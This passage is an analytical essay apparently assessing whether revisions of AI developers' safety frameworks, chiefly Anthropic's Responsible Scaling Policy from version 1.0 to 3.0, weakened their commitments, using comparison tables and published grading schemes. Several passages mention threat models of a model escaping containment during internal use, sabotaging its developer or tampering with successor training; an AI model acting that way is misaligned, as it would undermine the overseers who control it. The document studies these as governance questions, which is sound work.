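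Developers' own summaries are a poor substitute for a crosswalk. By Zhu's stricter measure, 64 per cent of material changes were either left out of the developer's account of the revision or mentioned without their direction or substance. This was true of 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings.

A redline, a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked, solves this part of the problem. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found that it showed all five material changes. By the stricter measure, a reader who had only Anthropic's other notes would have missed two of them. But a redline does not show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken protection, and it helps least with a complete rewrite, where almost every line is new. All five redlined revisions that Zhu counted are Anthropic's, but the company's version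 list has no redline for version 3.0, the policy's largest rewrite. An outside reader has filled part of the gap with a website, described in the post *Side by Side Comparison of RSP Versions*, that shows all versions of the policy next to one another.

The best evidence for a redrawn threshold comes from taking a real model with published test results and asking what each version of the framework would have required before its release. This needs no common scale, because both versions are applied to the same model. It can work even with vague wording if the model is so capable, or so weak, that every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Stelling and colleagues mention such a case at xAI, which is not one of the three developers. Its model Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds in the company's draft framework, and the final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained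 those thresholds.

However, using one model checks only one point of the function. In the numerical example, the revision would appear to raise protection if the coder used a model at 60 and to lower it if the coder used a model at 80, so a coder needs several models of different strength. Developers also tend to publish results from the tests that their current framework calls for. If nobody ran the old test on a new model, the coder has to estimate how the model would have done.

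### Can the published grading schemes compare two versions?

Several groups have graded frameworks, and a coder would save a lot of work if they could subtract the old grade from the new one.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

- credibility, or how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it;
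- robustness, or how well it allows for uncertainty;
- feasibility, or how hard the commitments are to meet;
- compliance, or how likely the company is to keep them;
- empowerment, or whether the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy;
- transparency, or whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them;
- external scrutiny, or whether third parties review the framework and how the company applies it.

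Twenty-one indicators describe what graders should look for. The paper suggests collecting grades through surveys, through expert panels that discuss and revise their answers, or through audits with access to confidential information. It contains only sample grades for five unnamed frameworks.

The rubric can show that one framework is better than another, but it is a poor test for regression. A developer that halves its promises makes them easier to keep, so its feasibility grade may go up. The robustness grade depends partly on whether the company regularly updates its framework, so even a harmful revision could count in its favour. Each grade also covers such a wide range that a framework could lose an important safeguard and still get a D.

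Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because the criteria are not equally important. For readers who want one anyway, they suggest multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplying gives a low grade to a framework that is very bad in one area. But the weights don't affect a comparison between two versions of a framework, because they multiply both versions' scores by the same amount.

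In SaferAI's much more detailed study, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

| Framework | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
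|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The overall scores depend on weighting, as the sums in the numerical example do. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of governance. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead by about 33 to 29.

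Unlike the 2024 rubric, SaferAI's criteria have been used to compare versions of a framework. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues rescored the criteria affected by the changes. They marked both companies down for replacing firm commitments with discretionary language, and Google DeepMind for defining its thresholds less precisely. They thought some changes might reflect learning, but that outsiders could not easily tell without a published explanation. Their tables of changes list only losses and omit how far each score fell, so they cannot replace an aggregate test.

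Another limitation is that the criteria measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining thresholds while setting them too high to catch dangerous capabilities in time. A developer's score could fall if it made a threshold vaguer, but it would not change if the developer moved its hacking threshold from 20 to 50 per cent and kept the wording just as precise.

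Comparing scores from different years is riskier still, because the graders also revise their methods. SaferAI's 2024 edition covered all of a company's public documents, while its 2025 study covered only the frameworks. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a D+. By December the institute had raised the grade to a C+, although SaferAI had marked down the version that Google DeepMind published in between. The institute had also cut its indicators in this area from five to four, so the higher grade is not evidence that the framework improved.

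## Would Anthropic's 2024 rewrite and 2025 amendments have failed?

Anthropic revised its framework three times between October 2024 and May 2025, and all three revisions fail both the strict test and the justified test. Under the aggregate test, version 2.0 probably fails, version 2.1 narrowly passes and version 2.2 fails. Version 2.0 is the hardest to judge because Anthropic rewrote almost the whole document.

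### The AI Safety Levels

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level described what a model could do and specified the safeguards it needed.

- ASL-1 is for models that plainly cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. They need no safeguards.
- ASL-2 was for Anthropic's models of the time, such as Claude 2. A model at this level might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Its weights need protection from opportunistic thieves.
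- ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. They need much stronger security, and experts must try and fail to get dangerous help from them before release.
- ASL-4 and higher levels were left for later.

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean a model directly causing something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could protect them.

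In version 2.0, Anthropic used "ASL" only for safeguards. A list of capability thresholds now determined which safeguards a model needed, and a threshold could require only one of a level's two standards. For example, a model might need the ASL-3 security standard, which protects its weights from theft, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard, which protects against misuse.

### What changed in version 2.0

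This table compares the main obligations in the two texts.

| Obligation | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests | Every three months | After six months of accumulated improvements | Weaker |
| Tests during training | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, even mid-training | After a fourfold rise, with no mention of mid-training | Weaker |
| Margin for error | Preset tests, meant to trigger well short of the danger | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Not comparable |
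| Autonomous replication | ASL-3 once a model passes half of a set of tasks | More tests, and an aim to be close to ASL-3 security | Weaker |
| CBRN weapons | ASL-3 if a model "substantially" raises the risk of catastrophe | ASL-3 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training | Not comparable |
| Cyberattacks | ASL-3 if a model "substantially" raises the risk of catastrophe | Continuing study, with no threshold | Weaker |
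| Defining ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model any further | Promised, with a check against the new thresholds before release | Undecided |
| Escape by the model itself | Part of "containment" | Not part of "security" | Weaker |
| Theft by states (ASL-3) | Must cost them "significant expense" | State programmes that target Anthropic are out of scope | Weaker |
| Copying a model through its answers (ASL-2) | Monitoring required | Dropped | Weaker |
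| Releasing an ASL-3 model | A list of measures | Seven criteria that Anthropic must argue it has met | Not comparable |
| Missing safeguards | Pause training | Use equivalent interim measures or withdraw the model, and train nothing as capable until security is ready | Not comparable |
| Exception to the rules | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments | A rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Weaker |
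| Preparing for a pause | Plans and finances that can support one | Drills, and a warning to staff that one may come | Weaker |
| Misaligned goals | No duty at ASL-3 | A safety argument expected once a model automates entry-level research | Stronger |
| Written records | Results go to the board, and to the public where possible | Formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | Stronger |
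| Compliance | An anonymous reporting channel by the time of ASL-3 | A channel at once, protection from retaliation, and an outside review about once a year | Stronger |
| Telling the government | No general duty | Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Stronger |

Anthropic kept the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute requires new tests, but dropped the safety margin that went with it. In 2023 it aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and the next test comes at 396 units at the latest. That is past the trigger but still well short of 600, because the sixfold margin is larger than the fourfold gap between tests.

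Anthropic had only "aimed" for a sixfold buffer in its earlier policy. Version 2.0 replaced that figure with a requirement to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques for improving models after training. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Putting the burden of proof on Anthropic makes the policy more cautious, which is an improvement. But outsiders can no longer check the margin against a figure, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is good enough.

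The 2024 rewrite more clearly weakened the rule on autonomous replication. The 2023 test used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple worm that spreads across a test network of undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks meant ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic made a similar level of ability a "checkpoint", defined as being able to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to run more tests and publish an update, but would only "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" ASL-3 security.

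Anthropic also added a threshold for automating AI research, which applies if a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Version 1.0 would already have required ASL-3 for a model that can do a researcher's whole job, because such a model could almost certainly pass half of the 2023 tasks. The new threshold restores the security requirement, but at a higher level of capability and without the deployment standard. That omission matters even if nobody misuses the model, because the 2023 deployment measures included logging all internal use and monitoring the logs for unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

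The 2024 rewrite weakened the policy on cyberattacks, a change that Anthropic's changelog of the "most notable changes" doesn't mention. The misuse half of the 2023 definition covered any deliberate catastrophe, and expert testing had to include cybersecurity "at a minimum". In 2024 the only misuse threshold was for CBRN weapons. Anthropic put cyber operations on a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards, and it could test for them before or after release. Its reasons were that the right threshold was unclear and that the same abilities might help defenders. A model that made catastrophic cyberattacks much easier would have needed ASL-3 under version 1.0 but only further study under version 2.0.

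The change from "containment" to "security" had little immediate effect. Containment covered both theft of a model and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use", but Anthropic said in 2023 that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to overcome even simple security measures, so its ASL-3 containment rules mostly addressed theft. The narrower term mattered more for later levels, where escape would be a serious possibility. Anthropic also dropped a concrete rule, its 2023 promise to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, so that others could not use them to build dangerous models.

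The 2023 exception covered a scenario in which a "rogue state" was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation, but it no longer had to consult governments first. By July 2026, Anthropic had expanded its treatment of the subject from a footnote to an appendix.

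The clause also reverses a principle from the first version. In 2023 Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models when measuring how much risk its own models added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The 2024 clause is based on the opposite idea, that Anthropic's contribution is small if someone else is already creating the danger. One of the new criteria for releasing an ASL-3 model has a similar problem. Testers must show that attackers are highly unlikely to get help that greatly increases their ability "relative to other available tools", which could include a rival's chatbot.

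The gains are mostly procedural. For each model that needs full testing, Anthropic must argue in a Capability Report that the model is far enough from every threshold. If a model needs ASL-3, Anthropic must argue in a Safeguards Report that the protections are adequate. Both reports draw on safety cases, the structured arguments that high-risk industries use to show that a system is safe. The company also promised to seek outside experts' views, to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards every year, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

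The biological threshold also became much easier to apply. Anthropic would compare what people with basic scientific training, given funding and up to a year, could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The 2023 wording had specified almost none of this.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents the revision as the result of a year's experience. The company said its core commitment had not changed, and listed the shortfalls from its first compliance review, including the evaluations it finished three days late. It had used the extra days to improve the tests. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks from version 1.0 with tasks it considered more accurate, although it had been unclear how and where to record such a change. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible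 policy and a better process for tracking compliance.

A three-day delay is a weak reason to double the testing interval. Anthropic's better reason, given in its changelog, was that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is plausible because good tests for bioweapons risk may involve controlled trials with human participants, which are hard to design, run and analyse every quarter.

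Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping preset tests. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each set in advance, and that a fixed test could miss new dangers or raise a false alarm. It also said the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to determine exactly how large a buffer it needed, which would mean the sixfold figure in version 1.0 was more precise than anyone could justify.

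On autonomous replication, Anthropic said it had set the threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard", but it gave no test result or analysis to support this. The changelog has no entry for the competitor clause.

### How outside readers judged it

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI developers' safety commitments, wrote an early and detailed critique, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He accepted much of the revision. He thought six months between full assessments was fine for the time being, and that it was reasonable to replace lists of safeguards with a promise to argue that the safeguards work, because the right ones are hard to name in advance. He also praised Anthropic for publishing its non-binding plans for ASL-3.

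His main objection was that a policy built on arguments needs someone independent to judge them. The procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he would have preferred strong third-party auditing. He said the policy therefore fails the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist well known for his scepticism about catastrophic risk. A policy passes if other companies could adopt it and be safe, whatever their leaders believed.

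Stein-Perlman also found a gap in the testing schedule. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment, but did not say how often. If it checked every two months, it might find that no assessment was due at five and a half months and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already required an assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought the intention was to start the tests at six months, whereas version 1.0 had implied a deadline for finishing them. Stein-Perlman complained that he could no longer say exactly what the company had promised, though he did not expect it to exploit the gap.

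That exchange supports marking the interval as weaker by more than three months, because the new text sets no date for the check and, strictly, no deadline for finishing the tests. Anthropic said only that testing and the resulting decision should "ideally" take about a month.

A staff member of SaferAI, whose 2025 grades the previous section discussed, went further and called the new policy weaker and vaguer. Someone who replied in the same thread checked this claim part by part. They agreed that the policy was vaguer, that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old threshold for replication, and that the ASL-3 deployment standard was somewhat weaker. They did not find the biological threshold clearly weaker, except that it might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups. Nor did they find ASL-3 security weaker, because both versions were vague.

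The last point is debatable. Another commenter argued that the new security standard is more specific on the points that matter most, since it lists which attackers are in scope and how Anthropic must check its defences. That is true, and it makes the standard easier to test, but the standard also covers fewer attackers. In 2023 Anthropic promised that even a state could not steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. In 2024 it excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic and kept only those that use broad, untargeted methods.

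The thread also shows that the old text was less clear than its numerical threshold makes it seem. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own threshold for replication, but withdrew the charge after other readers examined the wording. Version 1.0 can be read as requiring ASL-3 when a model passes half of the five listed tasks, or when it passes half of all tasks of that kind, with the five serving only as a sample. On the second reading, five tasks are too few, because a model that can pass exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five and so missing the 50 per cent threshold. Anthropic was right that the preset test needed work, although a longer list of tasks would have solved this problem.

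### The verdict on version 2.0

Version 2.0 fails the strict test because it lengthens the testing interval, which Anthropic itself describes as a change from three months to six. Under the strict test, weakening one obligation is enough to fail.

The aggregate test is less certain. In the table, nine obligations are weaker, four are stronger and five have no clear direction. With equal weights, the total is 4 − 9 = −5. It falls to −10 if all five unclear changes count as losses and rises to 0, which is not a fail, if they all count as gains. Version 2.0 therefore avoids failing only if all five are gains and losing the replication threshold for safeguards counts no more than gaining a reporting duty.

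This result depends on how one reader divided the text. Splitting the compliance row into four obligations would add three points, while listing each dropped ASL-3 measure separately would subtract several. A fail is still the more defensible verdict, although there are good reasons to give the procedural gains more weight. Version 1.0 required much less documentation, and a threshold is of little use if nobody records how the company decided that a model was below it. But the new reports document decisions that Anthropic's own executives make, and they cannot make up for a threshold that no longer exists.

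The change to the testing interval comes closest to passing the justified test, which requires evidence, necessity and a substitute. Anthropic reported a real problem from its own experience and promised more thorough assessments in return. But it could have kept a short round of tests every three months and required the full assessment every six, so the change was broader than necessary.

Anthropic also had a sensible reason to drop monitoring for distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. It argued that copying a model below every dangerous threshold does not give anyone a dangerous model. That argument might excuse this one change, but Version 2.0 also fails this test, because Anthropic published no evidence for weakening the replication threshold, the cyber threshold and the emergency exception, and put nothing equally binding in their place.

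### Version 2.1: did the split lower security?

In March 2025 Anthropic added a second threshold for CBRN weapons, CBRN-4, and split its AI research threshold in two. CBRN-4 applies to a model that could make a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists roughly as capable as a world-class state bioweapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

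Anthropic split its old research threshold into AI R&D-4, which covers automating an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5, which covers dramatically accelerating AI progress. Whether the split lowered security depends on how far the test treats an expectation of stronger security as a commitment.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Security for a model that automates an entry-level researcher's work | At least ASL-3, with a higher standard expected | ASL-3 |
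| Security for a model that dramatically accelerates progress | At least ASL-3, with a higher standard expected | At least ASL-4, with a higher standard possible |
| Argument about misaligned goals | Expected in both cases | Required for the first model, expected for the second |

The split kept ASL-3 as the firm requirement for the automated researcher, so a company that provided only ASL-3 security would have complied with both texts. But it removed Anthropic's statement that it expected to need a higher standard, one that would protect the weights from states. Readers therefore had less reason to expect the stronger security Anthropic had described when it launched version 2.0, when it said the research threshold would require "elevated security standards (potentially ASL-4 or higher standards)". A statement of intent ranks above silence on the scale of bindingness used here, so removing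 it was a small weakening.

Anthropic did say in version 2.0 that it would specify these requirements more precisely later. It also made the argument about misaligned goals a firm requirement. That argument must identify the most pressing risks from a model with such goals and explain how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. For a model that works inside the company as a researcher, this may matter more than extra protection against foreign spies. But it covers a different risk, and the weights would still be less well protected against theft than version 2.0 had led readers to expect.

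At the upper threshold, the minimum rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4, a clear improvement for a very capable model. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2 times from more computation, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from better post-training techniques. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

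When the definition first appeared in version 2.0, Stein-Perlman pointed out that it sets a higher bar than doubling the pace of research. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, better methods must provide all the extra growth. Methods normally contribute a factor of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 a year and would have to contribute about 35 × 35 ÷ 4.2 = 292, which is 2.7 years of normal progress in methods. He also noted that if a company waits until it observes a thousandfold increase in a year, progress will already be faster than that by the time it acts. Anthropic's definition partly allows for this, because a projected increase counts as well as an observed one.

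Two smaller edits instead weakened the policy. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to update its list of thresholds to consider further risks when a model reached the autonomy checkpoint, and it named autonomous replication as an ability that might need attention. In version 2.1, it promised only to begin testing for such risks at that point. This removed the most direct way for replication to become a threshold again.

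The company also formally dropped its promise to define each safety level before it built models at the level below. Version 2.0 had kept a looser form of this promise, so the first table leaves it undecided. One passage called for a check against the future ASL-4 thresholds before Anthropic released an ASL-3 model, and another seemed to require the check before further training as well. Anthropic said the promise added "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards, and to specify the safeguards for any threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it.

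The replacement is sensible and may work better than numbered levels. It is also easier to satisfy, because a company can reconsider its list and add nothing, whereas the original promise required it to produce a definition and tests.

Version 2.1 therefore fails the strict test because of three modest losses: the expected security for an automated researcher, the update at the checkpoint, and the promise to define the next level. It also makes four gains: CBRN-4, the ASL-4 minimum, the firm duty to argue about misaligned goals, and the promise to specify safeguards before training. With equal weights, the revision scores 4 − 3 = 1 and passes the aggregate test. It would fail if the first loss, the expectation of state-proof security, counted more than twice as much as each of the other changes. That weighting is possible but hard to defend, since the expectation was never binding.

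It narrowly fails the justified test. Anthropic explained why it dropped numbered levels and offered a substitute, but it gave no reason for the other two losses. It wrote in its changelog only that it had "provided additional detail" on the safeguards for AI research.

### Version 2.2: the insider footnote

Six weeks later, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders. The ASL-3 security standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it protects against, and the footnote specifies which employees are excluded. In version 2.1, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled agent working for a foreign intelligence service, and had promised to reduce "most insider risk".

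In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to reduce only the risk from "basic" insiders, newly defined as those with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. Insiders who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, are "sophisticated". An engineer of ordinary skill with no link to any state is therefore a sophisticated insider if the job involves those systems. The standard still covers employees who would have to break in, but not those who could already reach the weights.

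The company gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For biological weapons, it said the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than through theft. It thought the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For automated research, it saw the main danger as the model sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

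The first argument relies on how few employees might be able to steal a model, but any one of them could publish it for anyone to use. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it cannot recall a published copy. A jailbreak may well be the more likely route to misuse, but that does not make the risk of theft negligible. In 2023 Anthropic said that a stolen ASL-3 model would carry "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse".

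The argument about sabotage is better, and it helps explain why version 2.1 no longer mentioned state-proof security for an automated researcher. But it can't count in that revision's favour, because Anthropic published it six weeks later and a coder may use only what the developer had published by the date of the change. It also departs from Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4, where the concern about automated research was that stolen weights would give "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program".

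Version 2.2 fails all three tests. One obligation is weaker and none is stronger, so the aggregate score is negative whatever weight the obligation has. Anthropic gave reasons but no evidence, such as an estimate of how many employees had access or how likely a leak was. It could have made a narrower edit, such as keeping these insiders in scope and requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic had promised that kind of control for ASL-3 in 2023 and still planned it in October 2024. Its only substitute was a general commitment to keep improving its protections, which version 2.1 already contained in similar words.

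Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 standard only days after this edit. The timing suggests the company may have found the old wording too demanding once it had to comply, but this does not affect the marks, because a reader on 14 May had only the new footnote and the reasons for it.

### Against the high-water mark

Some protections fell further over the whole period than the changes from one version to the next suggest. The next table applies the texts to five imagined models, each with only the ability described and any lesser abilities it implies.

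| What the model can do | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete expert tasks of two to eight hours on its own | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | More tests, with ASL-3 security as an aim | More tests, with a weaker ASL-3 security as an aim |
| Do an entry-level AI researcher's job | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | ASL-3 security, with more expected | Weaker ASL-3 security, and an argument about misaligned goals |
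| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-3, with ASL-4 still to be defined | ASL-3 security, with more expected | At least ASL-4 security, with an argument about misaligned goals expected |
| Help a beginner make a biological weapon | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | The same two standards, redefined | The same, without protection from insiders who have access |
| Make catastrophic cyberattacks much easier | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | Further study | Further study |

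Protection changed least for the biological threat, which Anthropic had studied most. It fell most for cyberattacks and for models that can work alone for several hours, and almost all of both reductions came in October 2024. A coder who compared version 2.2 only with version 2.1 would find one changed footnote and miss that an earlier version required ASL-3 for a model with dangerous cyber abilities.

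The table also credits Anthropic with raising a threshold. The 2025 text is the first to set a firm minimum above ASL-3 for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress. However, it describes ASL-4 security only as protection against theft by states. In 2023 Anthropic had listed some possible measures, such as the physical security that intelligence agencies use, but it called the list a guess, and the 2025 text did not commit the company to any of them.

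## Would Anthropic's 2026 rewrite have failed?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, fails the strict test and the justified test. It also fails the aggregate test, unless its new reporting duties are worth much more than the promise to stop, which Anthropic dropped in the same version. Anthropic has updated the policy four times since, and only one of those updates passes all three tests.

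### Plans and recommendations

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply the safeguards listed for a capability threshold to any model that reached it, with an exception if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 has two lists for each threshold. The first contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The second contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

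The two lists differ a good deal for novel biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. It thinks this would probably require security at about SL4. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections as strong as its current ASL-3 ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

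Version 3.0 also introduces Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. In a Roadmap, it publishes goals for improving its safeguards and grades its own progress, but it says these goals are not "hard commitments".

| Obligation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) | Mark |
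|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Use equivalent interim measures or withdraw the model, and train nothing as capable until security is ready | Delay a highly capable model in two situations that depend on rivals | Weaker |
| Doubt about a threshold | Act as if the model has crossed it | Act once Anthropic determines that the model has crossed it | Weaker |
| Safeguards for future thresholds | Specify them before training or releasing a model that needs them | No such duty | Weaker |
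| Security for an automated entry-level researcher | ASL-3 | None tied to this ability | Weaker |
| Security for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress | At least ASL-4 | Research projects on security | Weaker |
| Argument about misaligned goals | Required for an automated entry-level researcher | An expectation, and a recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 if a model significantly helps beginners | Not covered | Weaker |
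| Cyberattacks | Continuing study and tests | Not covered | Weaker |
| Preparing for a pause | Procedures and exercises | No such duty | Weaker |
| Telling the US government | Notice when a model needs more than ASL-2 | No such duty | Weaker |
| Outside experts' input | Anthropic "will" seek it | Anthropic will "usually" seek it | Weaker |
| Chemical and biological weapons made by beginners | Criteria for ASL-3 that Anthropic must argue it has met | Keep or improve the existing ASL-3 protections | Not comparable |
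| More advanced biological weapons | ASL-3, with ASL-4 expected | Protections as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Not comparable |
| Regular tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Results in each Risk Report | Not comparable |
| Going ahead because rivals have | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Explain the comparison and get approval from the board and the Trust | Not comparable |
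| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | Stronger |
| Sabotage by models | No separate category | Evidence and an estimate of risk in each Risk Report | Stronger |
| Public safety goals | None required | A roadmap | Stronger |
| Outside review of Anthropic's conclusions | None required | Required for a highly capable model if the public report omits a lot | Stronger |
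| Rivals' better safeguards | No duty | A "significant effort" to match them at similar cost | Stronger |
| Reports to staff | Summaries for most staff | Unredacted Risk Reports for all staff with regular clearance | Stronger |
| Complaints about breaches | An anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer | More than one recipient, and quarterly updates to the board | Stronger |

### When Anthropic still has to stop

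The pause commitment in version 2.2 had two parts. One was a detailed rule for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic already had in place by February 2026. The other was a general promise, at the front of the policy, not to train or deploy models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer contains the general promise, which was the part that still mattered because it alone covered more dangerous models.

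Instead, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in certain situations. It defines such a model as one that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. The next table compares the two versions for such a model with inadequate safeguards, assuming Anthropic has no interim measures that would protect it equally well.

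| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Stop | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model have contained the risk | Stop | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One of them is creating serious danger without equivalent safeguards | Stop, or lower the required safeguards and acknowledge the risk | May continue |
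| The evidence is unclear | Stop | May continue |

The last row is probably the most important, because companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have a reason to depart from its safeguards, whereas version 3.0 gives it a duty to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. GovAI describes this as a change of starting point, from strong protections that Anthropic could lower to weaker ones that it may have to raise.

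Anthropic also changed what it does when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2, it had to treat the model as above the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below. Under version 3.0, the AI research threshold applies when Anthropic "determine[s]" that a model has reached it. This raises the threshold without changing its definition, because a model with ambiguous test results no longer has to trigger safeguards.

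### The AI research and weapons thresholds

Anthropic deleted the lower of its two AI research thresholds. The remaining one applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is essentially version 2.2's definition of the upper threshold, AI R&D-5. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job but has less effect on overall progress than that now falls below the threshold, whereas it used to require ASL-3 security and an argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

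The new sabotage category covers part of the gap. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly use this position to make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by tampering with how Anthropic trains their successors. A model could meet that description before it could replace a junior researcher, so Anthropic may have to address the danger earlier than before. But Anthropic firmly commits only to describing the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place, and the level of risk. It says it expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models will not commit sabotage, but it offers no guarantee.

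Anthropic narrowed the weapons category in two ways. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and it limited the beginners' threshold to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", a qualification that version 2.2 did not have. Anthropic also stopped listing cyber operations as a capability under study. It did not explain why it removed nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, although GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

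### Do Anthropic's reasons justify the losses?

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 and defended it in a blog post. GovAI, drawing on that post, gives two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is the collective-action argument that if a careful company stops alone, it leaves frontier development to careless ones. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

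The justified test first requires published evidence. Anthropic offers a forecast about collective action, acknowledging that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considering it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic adds in its announcement of the new version that governments have been slow to act and that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. It cites RAND's view that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

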